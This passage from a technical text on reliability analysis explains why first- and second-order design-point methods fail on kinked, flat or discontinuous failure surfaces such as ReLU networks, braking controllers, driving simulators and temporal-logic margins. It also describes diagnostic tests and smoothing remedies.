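Finite differences estimate a second derivative from the values of g at three nearby points, and the estimate depends on their spacing. With a spacing of 0.01 around the design point, all three points lie on one facet and the estimated curvature is zero. With a spacing of 1, the estimate is 0.2, the value for the original curve. With a spacing of 0.001 centred on the nearest kink, where the slope changes by 0.02, the estimate is 0.02/0.001 = 20. This gives βκ = 60, for which the second-order formula is undefined.

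### Measuring the surface further out

In 1987, Der Kiureghian, Lin and Hwang proposed a form of SORM that does not need second derivatives. It finds points on the failure surface, typically one to three standard deviations from the design point, and fits a parabola through them. The *FERUM4.1 Users Guide*, the manual of a reliability toolbox, lists this "point-fitting" method next to the usual "curvature-fitting" one.

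Rotate the axes so that the first runs from the origin through the design point. Let h(t) be the height of the surface along that axis at a sideways distance t. The curvature on each side is then

κ⁺ = 2(β − h(t))/t² and κ⁻ = 2(β − h(−t))/t²,

and the estimate is

P ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ ½ [1/√(1 − βκᵢ⁺) + 1/√(1 − βκᵢ⁻)],

with one factor for each sideways direction. For the surface made of straight pieces, the height at t = ±1 is 0.1 lower than at the design point. Both curvatures are 0.2, and the estimate returns to 0.00213.

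Point-fitting does well here because many small kinks together approximate a parabola. A few large kinks are harder to fit. For example, a surface might be flat at u₁ = 3 out to u₂ = ±0.5 and then fold towards the origin with a slope of 0.3. The nearest failure point is still (3, 0), and numerical integration gives a failure probability of 0.00225. For this surface, the point-fitting estimate depends on where the analyst places the fitting points.

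| Failure surface | Exact P | FORM | SORM from second derivatives | Point-fitting SORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 0.00213 | 0.00135 | 0.00213 | 0.00213 |
| Straight pieces 0.1 wide | 0.00213 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 | 0.00213 |
| Two large folds | 0.00225 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 | 0.0043 at t = 1; 0.0024 at t = 2; 0.0019 at t = 3 |

Repeating the fit at two or three distances is therefore a useful check. If the estimates differ by a factor of two, as they do for the folded surface, a parabola is the wrong shape.

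More inputs cause two problems. The first is more computation, since the method needs two surface points for each sideways direction, and each point takes a short search to find. A picture with 784 pixels needs 1,566 searches, and a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs needs 6,142.

The method also measures only along the chosen axes. Suppose there are 100 sideways directions and the two large folds run across a diagonal, so that the height depends only on s, the sum of the 100 sideways coordinates divided by 10. A step of 3 along any one axis changes s by only 0.3, so the point reached is still on the flat part. All 200 fitting points therefore lie on the flat part, and the method estimates the probability as 0.00135. The true probability is still 0.00225, because s is a standard normal variable and passes one of the folds in 62% of random draws.

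Line sampling avoids this problem by measuring the surface's height at random sideways positions. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) describes it as an improvement on FORM that averages along an important direction in the input space. The analyst draws a sideways displacement from the normal distribution, finds the height h of the surface there, and averages Φ(−h) over many draws. For the parabola, about 110 lines give the failure probability to within 10%, and the calculation works the same way whether the surface is a smooth curve or a chain of straight pieces. If a line crosses the surface more than once, the analyst must add up the probability of every stretch of the line that lies in the failure region.

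### What a kink does to the search

Each step of the HL-RF search treats the current facet as if it extended forever. When it does not, the search may never converge. One example is the earlier corner with two redundant sensors, where both readings must exceed 2.12 and g(u) = 2.12 − min(u₁, u₂).

At any point where u₂ is the smaller reading, the gradient depends on u₂ alone, and the search jumps to (0, 2.12). There u₁ is the smaller reading, so the search jumps to (2.12, 0), and it then alternates between these two points forever. Both points are safe, because only one sensor misreads. If the software stops at its iteration limit and reports the last distance as β, then β is 2.12 and the first-order estimate is 0.017, which is 59 times the true probability. Checking whether g is close to zero at the reported point reveals the error, because g is 2.12 there.

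Shorter steps can bring the search to the corner, but the usual convergence test then fails because it requires the line from the origin to the point to be parallel to the gradient. At this corner, that line makes a 45-degree angle with the gradient of each facet. The correct test is whether the point is a positively weighted combination of the vectors perpendicular to the facets that meet there.

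Kinks also create extra local nearest points where a search can stop. The smooth parabola has only one such point. Its straight-piece version has three, at u₂ = 0 and about ±0.06, because the two pieces next to the central one each contain the foot of their own perpendicular from the origin. A search that starts at u₂ = 1 moves to 0.60, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.12, and stops at 0.06. The error is harmless here because the search stops at distance 3.00015 and the nearest point is at 2.99975. On a trained network, the facets may lie in quite different directions. If the nearest facet is at distance 3 and the search stops on one at distance 4, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.00135.

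### Comparisons on image classifiers

The estimator that Tit and Furon compared with FORM uses an adversarial attack to find failing inputs close to the original image, then draws importance samples around them. Their comparison, on networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, also included SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts its sampling density in stages. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images. This dependence is serious on a kinked surface, because an attack that stops at the wrong facet puts the samples in the wrong place.

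Comparing FORM with SORM can mislead when the networks use ReLU units. Under normal noise, the two methods give the same estimate if the derivatives are exact, so their agreement isn't evidence that the surface is flat. Under uniform noise, they can differ by orders of magnitude even for a linear classifier, so a difference isn't evidence of kinks.

The sampling method that serves as the reference can also be wrong. Tit and colleagues studied an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each. Long runs of a gradient-guided sampler gave reference failure probabilities for one digit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ at ε = 0.15 and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at ε = 0.18. An older sampler that doesn't use gradients gave far smaller values unless each point made at least 500 moves per stage, while the gradient-guided one needed about 10. On ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, the older sampler returned a failure probability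 of zero, against a reference of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If FORM had been checked against the older sampler, an accurate first-order estimate would have looked far too high.

Gradients help in sampling even though they cause errors in FORM, because the gradient-guided sampler uses them only to propose moves. It accepts or rejects each move according to the actual values of g, so a misleading gradient near a kink wastes computation but does not bias the target distribution. The sampler needs much more computation than a design-point search, and the plotted runs on the digit network take roughly 10⁴ to 10⁶ network calls.

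Researchers have done little further work on design-point methods for neural networks. In early 2026, the University of Luxembourg's record of Tit and Furon's paper showed no citations in Scopus, and nobody seems to have repeated the paper's comparison. The estimators that *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes use splitting, gradient-guided sampling and probability bounds. Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), stresses the difficulty of applying traditional reliability methods to the high-dimensional data typical of deep learning.

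Readers can make the comparison on their own networks with *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the French defence and technology company Thales. It offers plain Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling, with normal or uniform noise, and finds the design point by either a Newton search or adversarial attacks. SORM is not among its listed estimators, but it would not improve on FORM for a ReLU network under normal noise.

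### Tests for kinks

A first test that takes little computation compares the gradient at the design point with the gradients at two other points on the failure surface, one 0.01 standard deviations to the side and the other 1 standard deviation. On a smooth surface, the change in slope is roughly proportional to the distance. For the parabola, it is 0.002 at the short distance and 0.2 at the long one. For the straight pieces, it is zero at the short distance and still 0.2 at the long one, which indicates a kinked surface whose second derivatives are useless. If the short step crosses a kink, most of the change may appear at once, so the analyst should repeat the test in several directions.

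The size of the change in slope also matters. Dividing it by the distance gives an effective curvature, and multiplying that curvature by β gives 0.6 for the parabola, which is far too large to ignore. A value near zero in every direction tested would support the first-order estimate.

With many inputs, a step of length 1 is too short. A random sideways displacement has a length of about 28 for an MNIST picture, so the longer step should be a full random draw from the normal distribution. The height of the surface there is then more informative than the angle between the gradients, because thousands of small changes in direction can leave the height almost the same. The heights can also be used directly in line sampling.

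Counting activation patterns shows how much of the neighbourhood the design point's own facet covers. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 sideways displacements, finds the surface at each one, and records which units are on. In the straight-piece example, about 4% of the draws would share the design point's pattern. For a network with hundreds of units, almost every draw may have its own pattern. Many of the kinks between patterns may hardly change the slope, so a high count of distinct patterns proves only that kinks are present. For a classifier, a low count can also miss kinks, because a change of the strongest rival class creates one without switching any unit. The analyst should therefore record the rival class along with the pattern.

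Restarting the search from random points tests for other local nearest points. If a local nearest point attracts 5% of the starts, 59 independent restarts have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If it attracts only one start in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 restarts. Restarts that all end at the same place are therefore only weak evidence of a single design point. Even a small network can have many such points; Bai and colleagues found 217 dominating points for one with 10 inputs.

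## Jumps and flat regions: switching controllers, simulators and tree models

The gradient on either side of a kink still describes part of the failure surface, but the search for the design point has no such gradient to follow on flat regions or at jumps. Systems that make decisions produce both flat regions and jumps, because the outcome changes little until the decision flips and then changes abruptly.

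Ordinary engineering models have the same problem. In *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, Vořechovský (2022) attributes it to discontinuous material laws, bifurcations (where a structure can suddenly settle into a different state) and inputs for which the model gives no reasonable response. He warns that classical gradient-based methods usually fail in these cases.

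### Where jumps and flat regions come from

| Source | Effect on g | What the gradient search does |
|---|---|---|
| Brake that triggers at a threshold | Flat in the sensor reading, with a jump where the reading crosses the threshold | Gives the reading no importance |
| Planner that picks one of several manoeuvres | A different smooth function for each manoeuvre, with a jump where the choice changes | Searches as if the current manoeuvre were the only one |
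| Object detector that reports an object or does not | Flat in the detector's score on both sides of the reporting threshold | Cannot move towards missed detections |
| Contact in a simulator | Jumps between a near miss and a hit | Follows the slope of the current outcome |
| Run that returns no answer | No value | Stops, or continues with whatever number the software substitutes |
| Tree ensemble | Constant in every cell, with jumps at the cell walls | Cannot take its first step |
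| Criticality measure with a cap | Flat wherever the cap applies | Cannot leave the capped region |

The slope of g may be irrelevant when a planner switches between manoeuvres. Suppose the planner chooses between braking and swerving by taking the option with the lower cost, in a situation where braking would leave a gap of 2 metres and swerving would end in a collision. The failure surface is then the set of inputs at which the two costs are equal, and its direction depends only on the costs. The gap after braking may stay at 2 metres all the way to that surface.

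Contact is the main source of jumps in physics simulators. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give the example of a ball thrown towards a wall, which travels far if it clears the top and otherwise stops short. Friction causes another jump, because its force reverses as soon as the direction of sliding does. Time-stepping can add more jumps, because a slight change of input can decide whether the simulator detects a brief contact. If it checks for contact every 0.05 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second moves a metre between checks.

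Each wall of a decision tree's cells depends on a single input, so a forest trained on a slanted failure surface reproduces it as a staircase whose normals are always parallel to one of the axes. The forest's failure probability can be nearly right even though every local measurement of the surface's direction is wrong. Because g can equal zero over a whole cell, defining failure as g < 0 instead of g ≤ 0 can exclude that cell's entire probability.

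Time to collision, a common criticality measure in traffic simulation, is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second give 6 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is faster, the vehicles are not on a collision course and time to collision is undefined, so software often substitutes a cap, say 10 seconds. Suppose the gap is always 30 metres and the closing speed has mean −2 and standard deviation 4 metres per second. The cap applies whenever the closing speed is below 3 metres per second, which is 89% of the time. This includes the origin, where the search usually starts. The next section discusses measures without such a plateau.

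The measure also determines which failure the probability refers to. Gyllenhammar (2025) points out in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* that importance sampling and subset simulation estimate the probability of only one failure case, such as a collision.

### The search on a flat region

On a flat region, HL-RF divides zero by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number") in standard floating-point arithmetic. Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a loop that continues while the last step exceeds a tolerance stops, as it would after converging.

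Some programs prevent this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The formula then returns the origin, which means β = 0 and a failure probability of 50%. Someone is likely to notice such an absurd result. A message that the search found no failure is more dangerous, because a reader may take it as evidence that the failure probability is small, even though the search never left its starting point.

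### What finite differences measure at a jump

Finite differences may give a gradient at a jump, but the gradient's size and direction depend on the steps used.

Suppose g = 2 where 0.9u₁ + 0.436u₂ is below 3, and g = −1 everywhere else. The squared coefficients sum to 1, so β = 3, and the first-order estimate of 0.00135 is exact. The line from the origin to the design point makes an angle of about 26 degrees with the u₁ axis. FORM measures each input's importance by the square of its component in the unit vector along this line, which gives 81% for u₁ and 19% for u₂.

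Now take a starting point just inside the boundary, at (2.68, 1.30), and a step of 0.1. Nudging u₁ crosses the boundary, and so does nudging u₂. Both times g drops by 3, so both derivatives are −3/0.1 = −30, and the estimated direction is 45 degrees. The result changes with the distance between the starting point and the boundary:

| Distance to the boundary | Estimated gradient | Direction | Importance of u₁ and u₂ |
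|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.044 | (−30, −30) | 45° | 50% and 50% |
| 0.044 to 0.09 | (−30, 0) | 0° | 100% and 0% |
| Above 0.09 | (0, 0) | none | none |
| *True values* | | 26° | 81% and 19% |

No starting point gives the right direction. From (2.68, 1.30), the HL-RF step leads to (2.02, 2.02), a safe point 0.3 from the boundary. The gradient there is zero, so the search ends. If the software reports this point, β is 2.86 and the estimated probability is 0.0021.

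That probability is only about 60% too high, but the error in the importances can lead to a bad decision. Someone who believes the two inputs matter equally might pay for a better sensor for u₂. Halving the standard deviation of u₂ lowers the failure probability from 0.00135 to 0.0006, whereas halving that of u₁ lowers it to 8 × 10⁻⁷, a reduction by a factor of about 1,600.

### When exact derivatives are worse

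Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each arithmetic operation that a program carries out. At an if-statement, it differentiates the branch that the program took and ignores the condition that selected it, because selecting a branch is not an arithmetic operation. The computed derivative is therefore exact for that branch but does not account for the jump between branches.

A small slope can turn this into a serious error. If we add 0.2u₂ to g on both sides of the same boundary, keeping the drop of 3, the exact gradient becomes (0, 0.2) everywhere. From any safe starting point, HL-RF then moves in one step to (0, −10), where g is exactly zero. This point passes the usual convergence tests because it lies on a failure surface and the gradient is parallel to the line from the origin. The search returns β = 10 and a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, although the true β is 3.

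Restarts don't help in this example, because even a search that starts inside the nearer failure region goes first to (0, 5), which is safe, and then to (0, −10). Finite differences would at least have produced a strange gradient near the jump.

Suh and colleagues studied the same effect in controller training, where the aim is to find how an average outcome over random noise changes with a parameter. Their simplest case is a step function. Applied to reliability, it describes a system that fails when θ + w ≥ 3, where w is a standard normal variable and θ is a design parameter. At θ = 0, the failure probability increases with θ at a rate of 0.0044. But the derivative of the pass/fail outcome is zero for every sample, so averaging the derivatives gives an estimated rate of zero. Their spread is also zero, so an error bar computed from it would indicate perfect precision.

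Replacing the jump with a steep slope, as simulators often do for friction, makes the derivative estimate correct on average, but an estimate from a limited number of samples is usually far off. If a slope of width 0.01 replaces a step of height 1, and the noise is centred on it with standard deviation 1, about 0.4% of the samples land on the slope. With 100 samples, there is a 67% chance that none does, and the estimate is then zero. If exactly one does, its slope of 100 makes the estimate 1.0 instead of the correct 0.4. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

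In their ball-and-wall task, gradient descent with exact derivatives stalled on a flat region. In a task where a ball had to strike a pivoting bar, following exact derivatives pushed the solution past the point where the ball misses the bar. Estimates based only on the objective's values, not its derivatives, led to good solutions in both tasks.

Later work suggests that this bias matters less in many practical tasks. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failures in tasks built around jumps. But in a task with stiff collisions, where they expected bias, the main problem with the exact derivatives was high variance. The same was true on standard robot benchmarks, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged walker, even after they made the contacts 50 and 10 times stiffer.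 Weighting the two kinds of gradient estimate by their variance at each time step was enough to train good controllers.

This is encouraging for training but much less so for FORM, because training averages gradients over many noisy runs, whereas a design-point search uses the gradient at one point per step and has no spread of values from which to judge that gradient's reliability.

### A brake that decides a thousand times a second

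*Robust Design of Sensors and Functions in Vehicular Safety* (Stöckle, 2022) applies a first-order method from integrated-circuit design to automatic emergency braking and steering. Circuit designers call the reliability index the worst-case distance.

In one example, a car 10 metres from an obstacle approaches it at 10 metres per second. Once the brake triggers, the car slows at 10 metres per second squared. It should stop before the obstacle, but no more than half a metre before it, because customers dislike brakes that intervene too early. The brake must therefore trigger between 0.45 and 0.5 seconds after the start. The system measures the distance 1,000 times a second, and each reading has its own random error.

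The stopping position depends only on which reading triggers the brake, so it changes in steps of one centimetre. A small change in any of the errors usually does not change which reading triggers the brake. The stopping position is therefore flat almost everywhere as a function of the errors, and a gradient search on it cannot start because the gradient is zero.

Stöckle's adaptation instead approximates the boundary of each trigger decision. Whether a reading triggers the brake depends on the difference between the measured distance and the trigger distance, and this difference is a continuous function of the error. Each reading therefore has its own reliability index. If the errors are independent, multiplying the probabilities for the readings gives the result for the whole approach.

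The estimate has to include all the readings that could trigger the brake too early. Suppose the brake triggers when the measured distance falls to 5.1 metres and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The last reading that would be too early comes at a true distance of 5.51 metres. Triggering the brake there would require an error of 4.1 standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The reading before would require 4.2 standard deviations, the one before that 4.3, and so on. The probability that any of these readings triggers the brake is 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.7 times the estimate from the last reading alone.

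According to Stöckle, the adapted method can need far fewer simulations than a Monte Carlo estimate of comparable accuracy, but it requires access to the quantity that the controller compares with its threshold. An analyst who can run the braking software but not inspect it has only the stopping position.

### Driver-assistance software and discrete inputs

Some jumps come from the description of the traffic, not from the vehicle. Vehicle class and number of lanes are discrete inputs, and mapping each to standard normal space divides an axis into intervals. For instance, if 2% of the vehicles ahead are trucks, every value of u₁ above 2.05 represents a truck and every lower value represents a car. Along this axis, g is flat except for a jump at 2.05.

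Suppose that the system fails with cars when a second input u₂ exceeds 3, and with trucks when it exceeds 1.5. The true failure probability is

0.98 × Φ(−3) + 0.02 × Φ(−1.5) = 0.0027.

A search from the origin starts with a car and never reaches the trucks, because the derivative along u₁ is zero. It gives β = 3 and a failure probability of 0.00135, half the true value. The true design point is (2.05, 1.5), where trucks begin to fail, at a distance of 2.54 from the origin. FORM gives 0.0055 for that distance, twice the true value. Running a separate search for each vehicle class and weighting the probabilities by 0.98 and 0.02 gives the exact answer.

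Engineers from the carmaker Daimler and the software company Dynardo encountered this problem when they tested real driver-assistance code in simulation. Ansys' *Safety Assessment of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) describes a motorway scenario in which the vehicle ahead changes lane just before the end of a traffic jam, and the car behind must detect the queue and brake. Nine inputs, including the speeds and the moment of the lane change, were continuous. The number of lanes, the class of the vehicle ahead and the direction of its lane change were discrete. The limit state function was the time to collision, and a simulation counted as a failure if this time fell below a chosen threshold.

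The engineers ran the gradient search over the continuous inputs only, repeating it for different combinations of the discrete inputs. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, they found 20 failure points. The time to collision rose or fell almost steadily with each continuous input, so they expected the separate failure regions to come mainly from the discrete combinations. They used the 20 points as centres for importance sampling and did not rely on the first-order estimate. In *Application of structural reliability methods for the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Most, Rasch and colleagues also report that a scenario can contain several failure regions and that they had to extend the existing search procedures substantially.

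The gradient searches in the motorway example used a fast substitute model, which the engineers had fitted to simulator runs, initially 1,000 of them. On the substitute, importance sampling agreed very well with plain Monte Carlo, but the actual simulator gave a much larger failure probability, so the error came from the substitute rather than the sampling. The case study does not give a reason, but the substitute may have rounded off jumps in the simulator's response, as smooth functions do when fitted across a jump.

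Monte Carlo was too slow to check the result on the actual simulator. The evidence there is the agreement between two importance-sampling methods, one of which, the engineers say, can handle only a single dominant failure region. Ansys also sells the software used in the study. The example makes a good case for searching each discrete combination separately, but it is weaker evidence that the search found every important region.

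### Yielding materials and runs that return no answer

Structural engineers met similar problems earlier in finite-element models, which divide a structure into many small pieces. In a bilinear material, stiffness drops abruptly when the load reaches the yield strength. The structure's displacement has a kink there, not a jump. Before yielding, the displacement does not depend on the yield strength, so g is flat in that input.

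Suppose a structure moves by one unit per unit of load until it yields, and by 20 units per unit of load afterwards. The load has mean 8, the yield strength has mean 10, both have a standard deviation of 1, and failure means a displacement of 20. At the origin the structure has not yielded, so the gradient there has a component only in the load direction. The linear approximation therefore places failure at a load of 20, whatever the yield strength, and the first step of the search is 12 standard deviations long.

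At that point the structure has yielded, the gradient is much steeper, and the second step reaches the true design point, with β = 1.81. The importance of the yield strength rises from zero to 47%.

The detour does no harm in this two-variable example, but in a real finite-element model, a load 12 standard deviations above its mean may cause the solver to fail and end the search without a result. In 2006, Haukaas and Der Kiureghian examined the search for design points in nonlinear finite-element models. They addressed trial points too far out for the solver, and they proposed smooth material models to deal with the gradient discontinuities that abrupt yielding causes.

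Gerasimov and Vořechovský use the term "blind spots" for inputs at which a model returns no answer. A blind spot may mean that the structure has collapsed or only that the numerical method has failed, and the two have opposite effects on the failure probability. Counting all such runs as safe, then all as failures, gives a range for the failure rate. If 12 of 10,000 random runs fail and another 30 return nothing, the observed failure rate is between 0.0012 and 0.0042. Dropping the 30 runs without reporting them would hide that range.

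### Classifiers with vanishing gradients

A classifier can have a smooth margin and still give a search almost no gradient, depending on which output the analyst uses. Most networks convert their logits into probabilities with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose there are two classes, the logit of the correct class leads by 17, and this lead depends linearly on the inputs. If g is the lead itself, HL-RF reaches the failure surface in one step. If g is the probability of the correct class minus one half, the failure set is the same, but the slope at the starting point is about 25 million times smaller, so the first step goes about 700,000 times too far.

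Some defences against adversarial examples made the classifier's gradients useless as a side effect. For example, rounding every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before it enters the network makes the gradient zero almost everywhere but barely changes the network's decisions. A gradient-based attack then fails to find the nearest error, so the defence looks successful.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on gradients that misled the attacks, and adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen newer defences, although their developers had tried to test them with adapted attacks.

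A failed attack leads to an overestimate of β, as does a search that stops at the wrong facet. A warning sign is that random noise or a gradient-free attack finds errors closer to the original image than the gradient-based attack does.

### Tests for jumps and flat regions

*Halve the step.* On a smooth function, the estimated gradient settles down as the finite-difference step shrinks. At a jump it doubles with each halving until the step no longer reaches the boundary, and then drops to zero. For the earlier example, from a starting point 0.02 inside the boundary:

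| Step | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−30, −30) |
| 0.05 | (−60, −60) |
| 0.025 | (−120, 0) |
| 0.0125 | (0, 0) |

Random variation between runs also makes the estimate grow as the step shrinks. Running the simulator twice with identical inputs shows whether this is the cause. If the results differ, the analyst should fix the random seed or treat the random elements as additional inputs.

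To check for a jump, the analyst can scan g along lines through the candidate point. On each line, 41 evenly spaced points from one standard deviation before the candidate to one standard deviation beyond it give a spacing of 0.05 standard deviations. If the largest difference between neighbouring values is much larger than the rest, the analyst repeats the scan inside that interval. The differences shrink with the spacing if g is only steep there, but a jump keeps its full size. Ten bisections then narrow the interval containing the jump by a factor of about a thousand.

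Scans along the input axes can also recover the direction of the boundary. From the starting point in the table, the boundary is 0.0222 away along u₁ and 0.0459 away along u₂. The components of the normal are proportional to the reciprocals of these distances, 45.0 and 21.8, which gives the correct angle of 26 degrees. Each input needs several runs, so the total grows with the number of inputs.

A scan only covers its own line. In the example where exact derivatives led to (0, −10), a scan through that point would show a smooth function. A batch of 3,000 random runs would reveal the error, because it would contain about four failures on average, and even one failure would be practically impossible if β were really 10.

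*Counting identical values* across random runs can reveal flat regions, because a continuous g without flat regions almost never returns exactly the same number twice. In the time-to-collision example, 89% of the runs would return 10 seconds, so a search from a random starting point would have an 89% chance of being unable to move. A second count among runs near the candidate failure point is useful because a plateau far from any failure can be harmless once the search is past it. Some simulators set the gap to zero after every collision, which makes the whole failure side flat.

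If the software can log which manoeuvre the planner chose, which reading triggered the brake and which objects the detector reported, the analyst can compare these records for neighbouring inputs. Where a decision and the outcome both change, the comparison identifies the jump and its cause. This requires no additional runs.

*Compare the spread of g with the spread of its gradient.* Onoda and colleagues developed this test for simulators that supply exact derivatives. The analyst adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to a point and computes g and its gradient for each sample. If g is smooth, the variance of the gradient should satisfy, apart from sampling error,

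Var(∇g) ≥ 2(1 − c) Var(g)/σ² − 2 |mean of ∇g|².

The constant c allows for departures from a quadratic shape. Onoda and colleagues used 0.3 and found that values from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well on their tasks. The reasoning is that if neither the average slope nor the variation of the slope accounts for large differences in g, a jump probably does.

For the step from 2 to −1 with σ = 1 and samples centred on the boundary, half the samples fail, the variance of g is 2.25, and the right-hand side is 3.15. All the gradients are zero, so the inequality fails and reveals the jump. If the samples were centred on the origin, the test would usually miss the jump, because 87% of batches of 100 would contain no failure and g would appear constant. The samples should therefore surround the candidate failure point.

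## Smoothing or rewriting the limit state

An analyst who finds a flat region or a jump in g can replace g with any function that is zero or negative at exactly the same inputs, because the failure probability depends only on the sign of g. This is worth trying before smoothing, which usually moves the failure surface and changes the failure probability.

### Giving g a margin where it was flat

A simulator that reports only "collision" or "no collision" has still computed every position and speed along the way, and these can supply a margin. Gyllenhammar combines two measures, one for near misses and one for collisions. The brake threat number B is the share of the car's available braking that it would have needed, at the worst moment, to avoid a collision. The impact speed v is zero if there is no collision. The limit state function is

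g = 1 + τ − min(B, 1) − v,

where τ is the impact speed that counts as failure. In a near miss, g falls from 1 + τ towards τ as B rises from 0 to 1. After a collision the cap holds the braking term at 1, and g falls further as the impact speed rises, reaching zero at v = τ. The study sets τ at about 26.2 metres per second, where an injury model puts the probability of a critical injury at 40%. Failure therefore means a severe collision, not any collision.

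The test scenario is a cut-in, in which another vehicle changes lanes and ends up in front of the car. Gyllenhammar's team fitted a 15-dimensional statistical model to 12,443 recorded cut-ins. Twelve of the dimensions describe the other vehicle's path, and the other three are the duration and the car's initial speed and lateral position. The car had adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, and the team limited its sensing range to 30 metres. Without this limit, failures would have been so rare that a Monte Carlo check would have needed billions of runs.

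The team ran subset simulation 36 times and computed injury probabilities from all the samples:

| | Subset simulation, mean and standard deviation | Monte Carlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | (21 ± 2.5) × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Critical injury or worse | (2.2 ± 0.28) × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 |
| Simulator runs | about 96,000 per estimate | 193 million | 1/2,000 |

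The reduction in runs is smaller if both methods must be equally precise. To match the spread between repeated subset simulations, Monte Carlo would need at most about 11 million runs for serious injuries and 120 million for critical ones, or 110 and 1,200 times as many as subset simulation.

The overestimates are far too large to be due to chance. Gyllenhammar suggests that the injury model may be unreliable at its extremes, and notes that the Monte Carlo sample contains no collision above the 26.2 threshold. But if none occurred in 193 million runs, the probability of such a collision is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence, so missing those collisions could explain only about a hundredth of the gap for critical injuries. The weighting may explain more of it. The published formula assumes that each level passes a tenth of its samples to the next, but the first level passed only a twentieth.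 If the software used the formula as printed, this mismatch roughly doubled the estimates.

The new g also left a large plateau, because only about 6% of the random cut-ins gave a meaningful brake threat number. The first level therefore needed twice as many samples as the later ones. Gyllenhammar suggests adding a term for how close a scenario comes to producing a value, but warns that combined terms can pull the search in conflicting directions. The search also found severe collisions in which the other vehicle started almost in the car's own lane. These are hardly cut-ins, but the statistical model allows them. Monte Carlo drew from the same model, so comparing the two methods could not have revealed this flaw.

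Subset simulation uses g only to rank samples by how close they are to failure. Rescaling all of g therefore changes nothing, but rescaling one part of it can change the ranking. Suppose a run fails if either a distance margin or a time margin reaches zero, and g is the smaller of the two. Run A has margins of 2 metres and 1 second, and run B has 0.5 metres and 3 seconds, so B has the lower g. With distances in centimetres, A has g = 1 and B has g = 3, so the order reverses. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* that such choices can affect how well subset simulation performs. Normalising each part removes the effect of scale but not of a nonlinear change, such as taking an exponential. They propose a generalised algorithm that is robust to both, provided that the change preserves each part's failure set and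 direction of increase.

### Margins for requirements over time

Many requirements concern a whole run, such as that the car must always keep 2 metres from the vehicle ahead and must eventually reach the exit. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements, with a rule for computing a margin. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the margins of their parts, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. A positive result means the run met the requirement, so the margin can serve directly as g.

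The minima and maxima in the standard margin create kinks. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) also criticises the margin for reflecting only the most satisfied or most violated part of the requirement. For example, if the gap to the vehicle ahead is smallest at the fourth second, the margin has zero derivative with respect to an input that affects only the sixth second.

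A common remedy replaces the maximum of m numbers with

(1/k) ln(exp(ka₁) + … + exp(ka_m)),

which lies above the true maximum by at most ln(m)/k, a bound given in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019). Reversing the signs gives a smooth minimum, which lies below the true one by at most the same amount. For a gap checked at 100 time steps, with k = 10 per metre, the error can reach 0.46 metres. If one standard deviation of the input changes the gap by one metre, this error can move a failure surface from distance 3 to distance 2.54 and raise the probability from 0.00135 to 0.0055.

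The smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum, but the smooth maximum can exceed the true maximum and give a positive margin for a run that failed. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) avoids this by pairing a smooth minimum with a different smooth maximum, neither of which exceeds the true value, so a positive smooth margin proves that the run met the requirement. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) derives error bounds for whole requirements under four smoothing schemes, so an engineer can choose the one with the narrowest bounds.

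Such bounds also give a range for the failure probability. If the smooth margin is never above the true margin and at most e below it, every run with a smooth margin of −e or less is a failure, and every failure has a smooth margin of zero or less. The failure probability therefore lies between the probability that the smooth margin is −e or less and the probability that it is zero or less.

A larger k reduces the error but makes the bends sharper. According to *STLCG++* (2025), deep learning practitioners commonly start with strong smoothing and reduce it during optimisation. A design-point search can do the same, as long as the final check uses the original margin.

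### Smoothing the model itself

If the kinks come from the units of a ReLU network, the analyst can replace each max(0, x) with the softplus function, (1/k) ln(1 + exp(kx)). This is the smooth maximum of x and 0, so it exceeds max(0, x) by at most ln(2)/k, or about 0.07 for k = 10. The second derivative changes from an infinitely narrow spike at zero to a bump with the same area and a width of a few times 1/k.

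Softplus can restore the second-order correction, but only for a suitable k. Take the earlier failure surface made of straight pieces 0.1 wide, with a true failure probability of 0.00213, and suppose that the network has one unit for each kink, with u₂ minus the kink's position as its input. Replacing every unit with softplus gives:

| k | Distance to the design point | Curvature there | Second-order estimate |
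|---|---|---|---|
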